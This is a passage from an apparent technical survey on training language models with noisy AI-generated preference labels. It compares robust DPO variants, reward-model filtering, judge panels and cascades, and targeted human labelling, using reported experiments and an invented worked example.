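- q − √(ρq(1 − q)), but not below 0, if the model prefers A

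The setting ρ controls how far the label can move. At ρ = 0.1, any soft label between about 0.35 and 0.65 can cross one half, so the loss pulls the margin to zero and the model learns no preference. A label of 0.95 moves only to 0.88. Hard labels do not move at all, so DPO-PRO treats them exactly as DPO does. The method therefore depends on judges giving uncertain labels when they are wrong, which the judges in the relevance experiment described earlier did not do.

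A third approach is to learn the weights. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, weight each comparison by σ(a·m + b), where a small network computes a and b from the two responses' implicit rewards. The network learns weights that make the language model more likely to prefer the same response whether it is given the original prompt or a version translated into Chinese and back.

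With 20% random flips on TL;DR, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones. Consistency is also a weak test of correctness, because a model that has learned to prefer polished wrong answers will probably still prefer them after someone rewords the prompt.

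*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, which down-weights comparisons whose labels have a fragile effect on the model. GAPO moves the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the current batch's average margin, then measures the drop Γ in each comparison's own margin. The comparison's weight is βσ(γ − βΓ), with β and γ fixed, so a larger drop means a smaller weight.

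GAPO's weights are only weakly related to whether a label is wrong. After one pass through data with 20% of labels randomly flipped, the flipped labels had 16.9% less weight on average than the correct ones. Among the fifth of comparisons with the lowest weights, only 30.1% had flipped labels.

### Results when the errors follow a pattern

The papers on ROPO, DPO-PRO and meta-reweighted DPO test only random flips. These are the easiest errors for such methods to detect, because they don't form a consistent pattern across similar comparisons. In the tests of flipping-aware DPO, where the flips were predictable from length, ROPO was barely more accurate than plain DPO once 40% of UltraFeedback's labels were flipped.

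Cho and colleagues tested GAPO on both kinds of error. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the helpful-harmless data, flipping labels either at random or by length, with the length-based flips making the data increasingly favour shorter responses. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons on which each model ranked the recorded winner higher.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
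|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

GAPO leads DPO by 4 points at 20% length-dependent flips, but the lead disappears at 40%. Dr.DPO does worse than plain DPO from 20% onwards and ends up below chance. Dr.DPO probably fails because, once the model has learned to prefer short responses, the flipped labels have a low loss and the correct labels that contradict this preference have a high loss, so Dr.DPO down-weights those correct labels.

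Dr.DPO does much better when errors gather on close comparisons. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, made the chance of a flip depend on the difference in true reward, with an overall noise level of 40%. Their own method weights individual tokens. At each position it compares how probable the model finds the token in the chosen response and the one in the rejected response, each ranked against all the tokens in the batch. The weight is lower when the rejected token ranks higher. They also tested SamS, which selects comparisons within each batch. These are the win rates on the helpful-harmless data, as judged by a GPT model:

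| Method | Random flips | Flips concentrated on close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| SamS | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

All three methods beat DPO on both kinds of noise, but their leads shrink by more than 3 points when the errors are concentrated on close comparisons. The flip rate in this test never exceeds one half, so the majority label is correct for every comparison. PORT's gain may also come simply from its token weights, which can only range from 1.1 to 2.0 at the published settings and so increase every margin in the loss, much as a larger β would.

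DPO-PRO's results are less convincing even with random flips. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and measured how often a reward model preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones. With 30% noise, it preferred them 29.1% of the time for Dr.DPO, 28.2% for DPO and 27.8% for the best version of DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO scored highest without added noise (32.6%, against 29.8% for DPO) and at 60% noise (24.1%, against 21.8%). At 60% noise most labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. On a second task, writing reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with it. Noise is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the measurement may be unreliable.

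### Partial optimal transport

SelectiveRM, from the paper in which Pan and colleagues estimated noise rates with Cleanlab, explicitly compares examples with similar ones. It trains a reward model on single responses labeled good or bad instead of on pairs.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. SelectiveRM matches the recorded labels to the model's predictions. Let z_i be a numerical representation of prompt and response i from a frozen language model, r_i its recorded label, and r̂_j the model's prediction for response j. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

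C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

The first term is small when the two texts are similar, and the second is small when the label agrees with the prediction. Suppose a response has the label "bad", but the model gives its close neighbours a 90% chance of being good. Matching the label to a neighbour's prediction gives a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30, plus a small distance. Matching it to a response that the model confidently predicts is bad gives a loss of only 0.11, but that response is far away, which might add 1.5. If the label were "good", matching it to a close neighbour would give a total of little more than 0.11.

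Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, however expensive the match. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them, called the mass quota. With N labels, it chooses the amounts T_ij to

minimise Σ C_ij T_ij, with T_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j T_ij ≤ 1/N, Σ_i T_ij ≤ 1/N and Σ_ij T_ij = κ

If κ is 0.82, the method leaves the worst-fitting 18% of the total unmatched. The reward model then takes a training step on the loss Σ T_ij ℓ(r_i, r̂_j), in which unmatched labels have no effect, and the matching is repeated with the new predictions.

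Pan and colleagues prove a bound on the true loss over S, the set of kept items:

true loss on S ≤ W_κ + Ω(S)

W_κ is the minimum matching cost, and Ω(S) is the average loss between the recorded and true labels on the kept items, weighted by how much of each label the solution matches. The proof assumes that rewards change smoothly with the text representation and that the loss is symmetric, bounded and satisfies the triangle inequality. The cross-entropy loss used in the experiments is neither symmetric nor bounded.

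The larger problem is that the bound doesn't cover the dropped items, so a model could be wrong on all of them and still satisfy it. Systematic errors that remain after filtering are part of Ω(S), which nobody can calculate without reference labels.

The experiments used three datasets, with 20% of the good labels and 20% of the bad ones flipped. A small network learned to predict the labels from frozen representations. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the unflipped test labels that each model explained. ILDE is the strongest competing method.

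| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Transport without a quota | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Quota without text similarity | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The quota matters more than the comparison with similar texts, which adds only 0.01 to 0.03 once the quota is in place. SelectiveRM also modestly improves the results of reinforcement learning. Using it instead of the plain reward model raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of safe responses from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a toxicity benchmark.

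Pan and colleagues motivate SelectiveRM with errors that depend on content, but they describe the label flips in their experiments only by two rates, one for good labels and one for bad. Making the rates unequal, at 10% and 20%, barely changed the results, but that doesn't show how SelectiveRM would handle a judge that prefers polished wrong answers. They acknowledge that the method may fail when noise imitates a real pattern, such as in adversarial data, but an ordinary judge bias could also imitate one.

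### How much to drop

SelectiveRM works best when κ is about one minus the noise rate, which the developer doesn't know. Pan and colleagues estimate the noise rate as the share of labels that Cleanlab flags. This is 39% for the helpful-harmless data (HH-RLHF), compared with the 6% for UltraFeedback and 48% for SHP given earlier. A flag shows only that a model's prediction differs from the label. If a dataset's labels are evenly split, the predictions of a model that has learned nothing will differ from about half of them. SHP's 48% could therefore mean that the model predicts those preferences poorly, in which case setting κ to 0.52 would discard a lot of good data.

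A dataset with a low flagged rate can still contain wrong labels, because the model's predictions match consistent mistakes, so those mistakes aren't flagged. Pan and colleagues chose the three datasets with the lowest flagged rates and treated the original labels as correct. One of these, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4, so any systematic preference of GPT-4's would count as correct in both training and testing.

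### Two ways to drop the wrong labels

The first failure affects correct labels on comparisons that the model has not yet learned. Suppose a partly trained model picks the better response in only 60% of the invented dataset's 3,000 close comparisons, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. It contradicts 1,380 labels, of which 840 are correct and 540 are wrong. Dropping all of them lowers the group's flip rate from 30% to 22%. But on the 1,200 comparisons that the model gets wrong, it also removes all 840 correct labels, which could have corrected the model, and keeps the 360 wrong ones.

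Waiting until the model has learned more solves that problem but leads to the second failure. If the model can recognise the three groups and has learned the majority verdict in each, the filter drops every label that contradicts its group's majority verdict.

| Group | Labels dropped | Wrong labels among them | Labels kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 300 | 5,700 | 0 |
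| Close | 900 | 900 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Conflict | 400 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| All | 1,600 | 1,200 | 8,400 | 600 |

Three-quarters of the labels the filter drops are wrong, and the overall error rate falls from 18% to 7%. But most labels in the conflict group are wrong, so the filter removes all the correct ones there and keeps all the mistakes. The model is still wrong on all 1,000 conflict comparisons, and it becomes more certain because no remaining label contradicts it. Plain training would have stopped at a margin of −0.41, but after filtering, the labels no longer limit how negative the margin can get.

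Lower weights cause a milder version of the same problem. If the 400 correct conflict labels get half the weight of the 600 wrong ones, the effective flip rate rises from 60% to 75%.

A developer could check the judge's labels against a frozen model that was never trained on them. This prevents the labels from shaping the filter, but the frozen model may share the judge's bias toward polished answers. If it does, the filter will keep the comparisons that the judge mislabeled because of that bias.

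### Whether to train on hard comparisons at all

A developer could drop every comparison that seems hard instead of looking for wrong labels. This makes the most sense when hard comparisons have unreliable labels. In a small check on 128 pairs, Zhu and colleagues split the data by how clearly the untrained model separated the two responses. A reward model agreed with the human label on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs but only 59.4% of the others. In Wu's experiment, described earlier, reversing the labels on small-margin pairs also did far more damage than reversing those on large-margin pairs.

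Cho and colleagues tested selection directly, using the drop in margin Γ to rank the training data once before preference training began. They then trained a different method, SimPO, on part of the data. With 30% of the comparisons, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.8% for the least sensitive comparisons, 12.8% for a random selection and 9.8% for the most sensitive ones. Accuracy on 2,000 held-out comparisons gives a different picture:

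| Comparisons used | 30% of the data | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 62.1% | 67.6% | 74.7% |
| Random | 61.0% | 66.5% | 72.4% |
| Most sensitive | 61.8% | 67.2% | 72.6% |

By this measure, the most sensitive comparisons were slightly more useful than a random selection, though differences this small could be chance. The amount of data mattered much more. Training on a random 70% of the data beat training on the best-chosen 50% by almost 5 points, perhaps partly because more data meant more training steps. The most sensitive comparisons produced the largest margins after training, so the model was able to learn from them, and sensitivity is not the same as difficulty.

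In ROPO's experiments, dropping 20% or 30% of the comparisons worked better than dropping 10% when the labels were known to be noisy, although Liang and colleagues warn that dropping a larger share risks discarding many good labels.

Whether to remove hard comparisons should depend on why they are hard. When the two responses are close in quality, dropping each comparison does little harm because it matters little which response wins. Comparisons with hidden flaws may be the only examples that teach the model to value a correct answer over a polished one. If the judge labels most of these correctly, dropping them removes training signal that the easy comparisons can't replace. If it labels most of them incorrectly, removing the whole group is safer than filtering within it, since a filter would keep the mistakes.

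The stratified audit can show which case applies before any training on filtered data. The auditor runs the filter over the full dataset and checks what it did to the 600 comparisons with reference labels. In the invented example, the filter would drop about 10 wrong labels on easy comparisons and 60 on close ones, but also about 80 correct labels on conflict comparisons. A single figure for the whole audit would hide the loss of those correct labels, because the filter would still seem to remove mostly errors in the full dataset.

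## Adding repeated votes, other judges or human labels

The methods described so far use one label per comparison. A developer can also collect more labels for the same comparison from the same judge, other judges or people.

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. Suppose five judges label every comparison in the invented dataset. Each judge has the group's flip rate f, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five are wrong, which happens with probability

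10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵

| Group | Flip rate, one label | Flip rate, majority of five | Wrong labels after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 0.1% | 7 |
| Close | 30% | 16% | 489 |
| Conflict | 60% | 68% | 683 |
| All | 18% | 11.8% | 1,179 |

Voting reduces the total number of errors by about a third but adds 83 errors to the conflict group. That group makes up a tenth of the data and contains 58% of the errors that remain after voting.

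With ample data, the votes would not change which responses a flexible model prefers, because the most common label in each group stays the same. Voting is more useful when data is limited. On close comparisons, five votes raise the signal, 1 − 2f, from 0.40 to 0.67. By the inverse-square rule given earlier, one comparison with five votes is worth about 2.8 comparisons with one vote each. But five votes cost as much as labeling five comparisons once each, so it is better to label new comparisons unless prompts and responses are expensive to produce.

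### Repeating one judge

Running the same judge several times removes only the errors that change from run to run. Suppose a judge always picks the wrong response on 20% of close comparisons, and is wrong on one call out of eight for the other 80%. Its overall error rate is 30%. Taking the majority vote of five calls lowers this to 21%, and no number of calls can take it below 20%.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) separates judges' ranking errors into variance and bias. As judges used more computation, the variance fell steadily, but some bias remained. In Yagubyan's stress test, it took a majority vote over 11 calls, on average, to match the judge's own 50-call verdict 95% of the time. Such a vote shows what the judge usually prefers, which may still be wrong.

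Repeating a judgment a few times can still help. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that the majority vote of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it also agreed more often than the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but less accurate.

### Panels of different judges

Judges from different companies might be expected to make different mistakes, but their errors overlap heavily. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ, the average of k votes has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one vote. For independent votes the factor would be 1/k. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is therefore

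effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation φ for nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a preference benchmark with fixed correct answers, φ averaged 0.44, so the nine judges supplied 2.0 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would supply only 1/0.44 ≈ 2.3 effective votes.

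The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of those comparisons, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have reached 99.5% if the judges had been independent with the same individual accuracies. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy did not change the panel's result, and neither did Dawid–Skene, an expectation-maximization method that estimates each judge's error rates without reference labels.

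A panel does protect against choosing a poor judge. Kohli also tested the nine judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The judges matched the majority verdict of 100 people 67.5% of the time on average, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and 72.0% for the panel. The panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has no reference labels to identify the best judge, but a developer who has audited several judges can use the most accurate one.

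Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People often disagreed on these pairs too, which explains only part of the gap. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

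*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem on a larger scale, comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a panel's weak judges with strong ones may therefore make its votes less independent.

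They then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A preference judge could fail in the same way when a strong model's correct answer competes with a mistake that the judge would make. If other judges share the mistake, adding their votes will make the wrong label look more certain.

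### Deferring to a second judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge labels everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a more expensive judge. This costs less than having both judges label every item, but correlated errors limit the gain in accuracy:

gain over the second judge = (kept items only the first judge gets right − kept items only the second would get right) / all items

Items that both judges get wrong don't appear in the formula, because no rule for choosing between the two can correct them.

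In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often this happens. They collected 5,003 judgments of whether, or how well, a text met a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human labels, divided into nine panels. The first judge was either Jev, the probability-only judge mentioned earlier, or the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity. The second was one of three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

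The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels that used rating scales. Three language models judged these 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If their errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%, estimated from how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's confident errors, the models repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

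Some of these shared errors may be reasonable opinions. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of those. But the judges also gave the same answers as each other on items where the raters were unanimous.

The table shows the results with Jev as the first judge. "Best threshold" means the researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same items they used to measure accuracy, which overstates the cascade's accuracy. "Held-out threshold" means they chose it on one half of the texts and tested it on the other. Both columns give the difference from the best single judge in percentage points. The last column gives the cost of a cascade that matches the best language model's accuracy, as a share of that model's cost.

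| Panel | Best single judge | Best threshold | Held-out threshold | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, chemistry answers | 81.0% | −0.4 | −1.0 | 7% |
| HealthBench, health advice | 79.6% | +2.0 | +1.5 | 16% |
| ELLIPSE, learner essays | 29.8% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 100% |
| FED, dialogue turns | 70.7% | −5.2 | −7.3 | 46% |
| FED, whole dialogues | 59.7% | 0.0 | −0.9 | 78% |
| HelpSteer2, assistant replies | 54.3% | +0.6 | −0.9 | 36% |
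| LFQA, long answers | 71.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 | 39% |
| USR, topical chat | 70.6% | +0.3 | −0.7 | 48% |
| USR, persona chat | 74.6% | +1.3 | +0.8 | 31% |

No cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points in any setting tried with the inexpensive models, including more reasoning effort and judging a whole rubric at once. No jury, which decides by a majority-style vote, was significantly more accurate than the best single judge either. Cascades were far more useful for saving money, matching the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of the nine panels.

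Correlated errors were one limit on the cascades. Those that started with the Decider also had little room to improve, because it was already the best single judge on six panels. The tests had judges score single criteria rather than choose between two responses, so the exact gains may not carry over to preference labels, although Kohli's RewardBench result suggests that the correlation between judges' errors does.

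### What a thousand human labels can do

People can correct mistakes that judges share, but their labels are expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts each comparison at $0.10 to $0.70 and 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work. In that project, people fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons out of tens of millions. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the starting data brought almost no improvement.

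Suppose a developer buys 1,000 perfect human labels for the invented dataset. If they all go to the conflict group, they correct 600 errors. If the developer spreads them at random, about 600 go to easy comparisons and correct 30 errors, 300 go to close ones and correct 90, and 100 go to conflict ones and correct 60, for a total of 180.

The difference is larger after training. Labeling randomly chosen comparisons reduces the flip rate in the conflict group from 60% to 54%, so most labels there are still wrong and a flexible model still learns the wrong verdict on all 1,000 comparisons. If all the new labels went to the conflict group, about 170 would bring the flip rate below one half. With 400, the rate would be 36%, and training could average out the remaining errors with a reasonable amount of data.

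The stratified audit already includes 200 reference labels for conflict comparisons. Adding them to the training data would lower that group's flip rate to 48%. The developer would then need other reference labels to test the trained model.

*ACT as Human* (2025) recommends basing the number of human labels on the AI labeler's measured error rate, then adding a buffer for errors that the selection method misses. With a perfect selection method, the invented dataset would need 1,800 human labels. In the paper's experiments, a 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining gap in the trained model's performance on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. Fixing only the conflict group takes far fewer labels than this approach, which is meant to fix every error.

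### Choosing which comparisons people see

If the audit has found a group of comparisons with a high flip rate, the developer can have people label the whole group. Other methods search for individual errors. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) describes learning which comparisons people should label and which AI should label, then training on both sets of labels together. Most such methods depend on a model's prediction differing from the recorded label.

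*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on the AI labels and sorts the comparisons by margin, which is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. Labels with high margins are probably right. The method reverses labels with strongly negative margins, which are probably wrong, without human review. People check the comparisons just above that cutoff. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with high enough margins. The cycle then repeats.

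On the helpful-harmless data, this raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the comparisons. On TL;DR, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times that from choosing comparisons at random on the helpful-harmless data, and 5.3 times on TL;DR. The researchers then used the final reward models to relabel each full dataset and trained language models with DPO. The table shows how often each model's responses beat those of the model it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

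| Source of labels | Helpful-harmless | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers changed some of the "human" labels in this experiment. They trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, and treated the result as the truth. This changed 25% of the labels in the helpful-harmless data and 20% in TL;DR. It also made the labels easier for another reward model to learn, so the accuracy figures may overstate what the method would achieve with ordinary human labels.

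Sorting by margin also fails in a region where most labels are wrong, for the same reason as the filters in the previous section. In the invented dataset, people could check all 1,600 labels that a fully trained reward model disagrees with and fix 1,200 errors, but the 600 wrong conflict labels would remain and the model would still get all 1,000 conflict comparisons wrong. Checking a random sample of 170 conflict comparisons would have improved its final verdicts more. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ask people to check a small sample of high-margin labels at the start, but a larger sample, drawn separately from each group, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

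Other models can supply a second opinion that does not come from the suspect labels. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study labels that predict what particular people would prefer. Let p be the labeling model's probability that a person prefers response A, and μ the average probability from three other models. Each comparison gets the score

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

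This score estimates the squared error of the prediction, assuming μ is correct. If the labeling model gives A a 50% probability (p = 0.5), the score is 0.25. If it gives A 95% but the other models give A only 20%, the score is 0.72, so people review confident disagreements before uncertain verdicts. If all the models give A 95%, the score is 0.05, so people will probably never review a mistake that all the models share.

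In simulated tests, synthetic profiles stood in for people and labeled 20% of the comparisons, and the AI model's probabilities were used for the rest. A version of the method that also favored profiles whose preferences the model predicted poorly, along with a designated group, closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels only and training on true labels only. Choosing the comparisons on which the labeling model was least certain closed 40% to 49%. The gap was small, however, and that version beat the strongest competing method by at most half a percentage point. The labeling model had 4 billion parameters and the three reference models were much larger, so a developer might do better to have the larger models label the data instead.

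### Guaranteeing an agreement rate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that can give developers a guarantee about the labels that people never check. It uses about 500 human labels to choose the confidence threshold above which the judge's verdicts are accepted. The method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence limit on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people. It stops before that limit exceeds the target. With the paper's settings, the chosen threshold meets the target at least 90% of the time.

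The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves more comparisons for people. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of different human preferences, and average the probabilities. They also use a cascade, which starts with Mistral-7B and passes low-confidence comparisons to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the comparison gets no AI label.

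On chatbot comparisons with a target of 85% agreement with people, the cascade labeled 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the labels. When GPT-4 alone labeled every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. On TL;DR with a 90% target, the cascade labeled 56% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of splits. Without the confidence limit, setting the threshold where GPT-4's measured disagreement fell just below the allowed level met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

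The guarantee covers the average over all accepted comparisons, so it can hold even when most labels in one group are wrong. Suppose the judge in the invented dataset is confident on easy and conflict comparisons but unsure about close ones. It accepts 7,000 labels, of which 900 are wrong (300 easy and 600 conflict). Agreement is 87%, which meets an 85% target even though the judge is wrong on 60% of conflict comparisons. The developer can avoid this by using human labels from each group to choose a separate threshold for that group.

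### Human errors on hard comparisons

People also make more mistakes on the comparisons that judges find difficult. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison. These labels matched the majority 90.2% of the time where the judge gave a verdict and 81.5% where it abstained. Random guesses would match 69% to 75% of the time, because each person's label counts towards the majority, so 81.5% is only moderate agreement.

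Cong and colleagues, however, found almost no relation between which news summaries are hard for people to judge and which are hard for AI judges. The results may differ because Jung and colleagues measured confidence by having their judge imitate people with varying preferences. A judge's own uncertainty may be a weaker predictor of where people will struggle.

The human labels in RLTHF's datasets also seem to contain many errors. Training on the version with reversed labels raised DPO's win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on the helpful-harmless data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The researchers note that human errors tend to occur in the same comparisons that their method sends to people.

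These errors make the choice of comparisons more important. The table assumes people contradict the reference on 10% of easy comparisons and 18.5% of the others, based on the disagreement that Jung and colleagues measured. A negative number means the human labels add errors.

| Where 1,000 human labels go | Errors removed, perfect labels | Errors removed, imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easy group | 50 | −50 |
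| Close group | 300 | 115 |
| Conflict group | 600 | 415 |
| At random | 180 | 46 |

If the human labels are perfect, using them all on the conflict group removes about three times as many errors as spreading them at random. The ratio rises to nine when the human labels are imperfect, because the judge is then more accurate than people on easy comparisons, and human labels there make the dataset worse.

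Several people could vote on each comparison. Their errors seem less correlated than those of AI judges, since Kohli estimates that ten people supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks. If three people each made errors independently 18.5% of the time, their majority would be wrong 9% of the time. But a budget of 1,000 labels would then cover only 333 conflict comparisons and remove 170 errors, while using one label per comparison would remove 415. One person per comparison is therefore the better choice unless the developer needs dependable reference labels for testing. If people disagree because nobody has stated how to trade off the criteria, the developer should settle that rule before buying more votes.

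### Repairing demonstrations instead

Unreliable comparisons can also improve a model indirectly. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are example responses for it to imitate. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to replace bad demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

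1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it did not see, so that it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the labeler to compare each new response with the existing demonstration. Replace the demonstration if the new response wins, but limit replacements to the most confident 15% of the dataset.
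4. Fine-tune the original model from scratch on the revised demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model that supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's errors came from weak reasoning, so they were more systematic than random flips. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

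| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Neither noise-corrected loss solved the problem, but smoothing slowed the decline. Refinement also beat DPO on database queries, on safe instruction following, and on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model.

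Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to conflicting requirements for the penalty strength β. The starting model had learned errors from the bad demonstrations, and correcting them required a small β, which allows large changes. But with unreliable comparisons, a small β also let the model overfit to the labeler's mistakes. When they replaced the labeler with one that was always right, DPO improved the model and worked best with a small β. Refinement avoids this conflict because the model restarts from scratch each round, and a wrong comparison only leaves one bad demonstration in the data.

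The comparisons still have to be right often enough. Among the prompts where exactly one of the two responses is correct, let u be the share of all prompts where the new response is the correct one, v the share where the old one is, and a the labeler's accuracy on both. Without the 15% limit, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

ua − v(1 − a)

If u and v are equal, this is positive only when a exceeds one half, the condition Ye and colleagues give. If the labeler is right 40% of the time, as on the invented conflict comparisons, refinement helps only when new responses correct mistakes more than 1.5 times as often as they introduce them. Replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the models worse on every task, so the labeler's choices contributed something.

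Ye and colleagues also ran a study with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. The researchers ran two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model and collected 1,000 comparisons per round for each method. Refinement improved the model in both rounds. DPO with a small β improved it quickly and then stalled, while DPO with a large β improved it slowly. The workers seemed to find these comparisons fairly easy, so the study is weaker evidence about tasks on which people are usually wrong.

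## Testing the trained model

When the judge that labeled the training data also labels the test set, a model is marked wrong each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes. This is why the worse of the two models in the earlier example scored higher on the judge's labels. The table breaks those scores down by group for the plainly trained model, which is wrong on every conflict comparison, and a model that is always right.

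| Group | Plain model, reference labels | Plain model, judge's labels | Correct model, reference labels | Correct model, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Close | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Conflict | 0% | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| All | 90% | 84% | 100% | 82% |

The plain model leads by 2 points overall and by 20 points in the conflict group when scored with the judge's labels. Splitting the results by difficulty therefore strengthens the false impression that the plain model is better, unless the test labels are independent of the judge.

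### Independent test labels

Like the audit, the test set needs an independent reference, with human labels or an objective check in the groups with high flip rates. Using a model related to the training judge instead is particularly risky. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can overrate a model trained on data from a model related to the judge.

The test labels also have to be new if the developer has already used the audit's labels to choose ε, fit error rates or repair the training data.

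When labels are limited, testing two models on the same comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy. Suppose a robust method raises accuracy on 200 conflict comparisons from 45% to 55%, and exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of them. The standard error of the 10-point gain is then √((0.30 − 0.10²)/200), or 3.8 points. If each model were tested on its own set of 200 comparisons, the standard error would be 5.0 points.

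### Testing the responses as well as the reward

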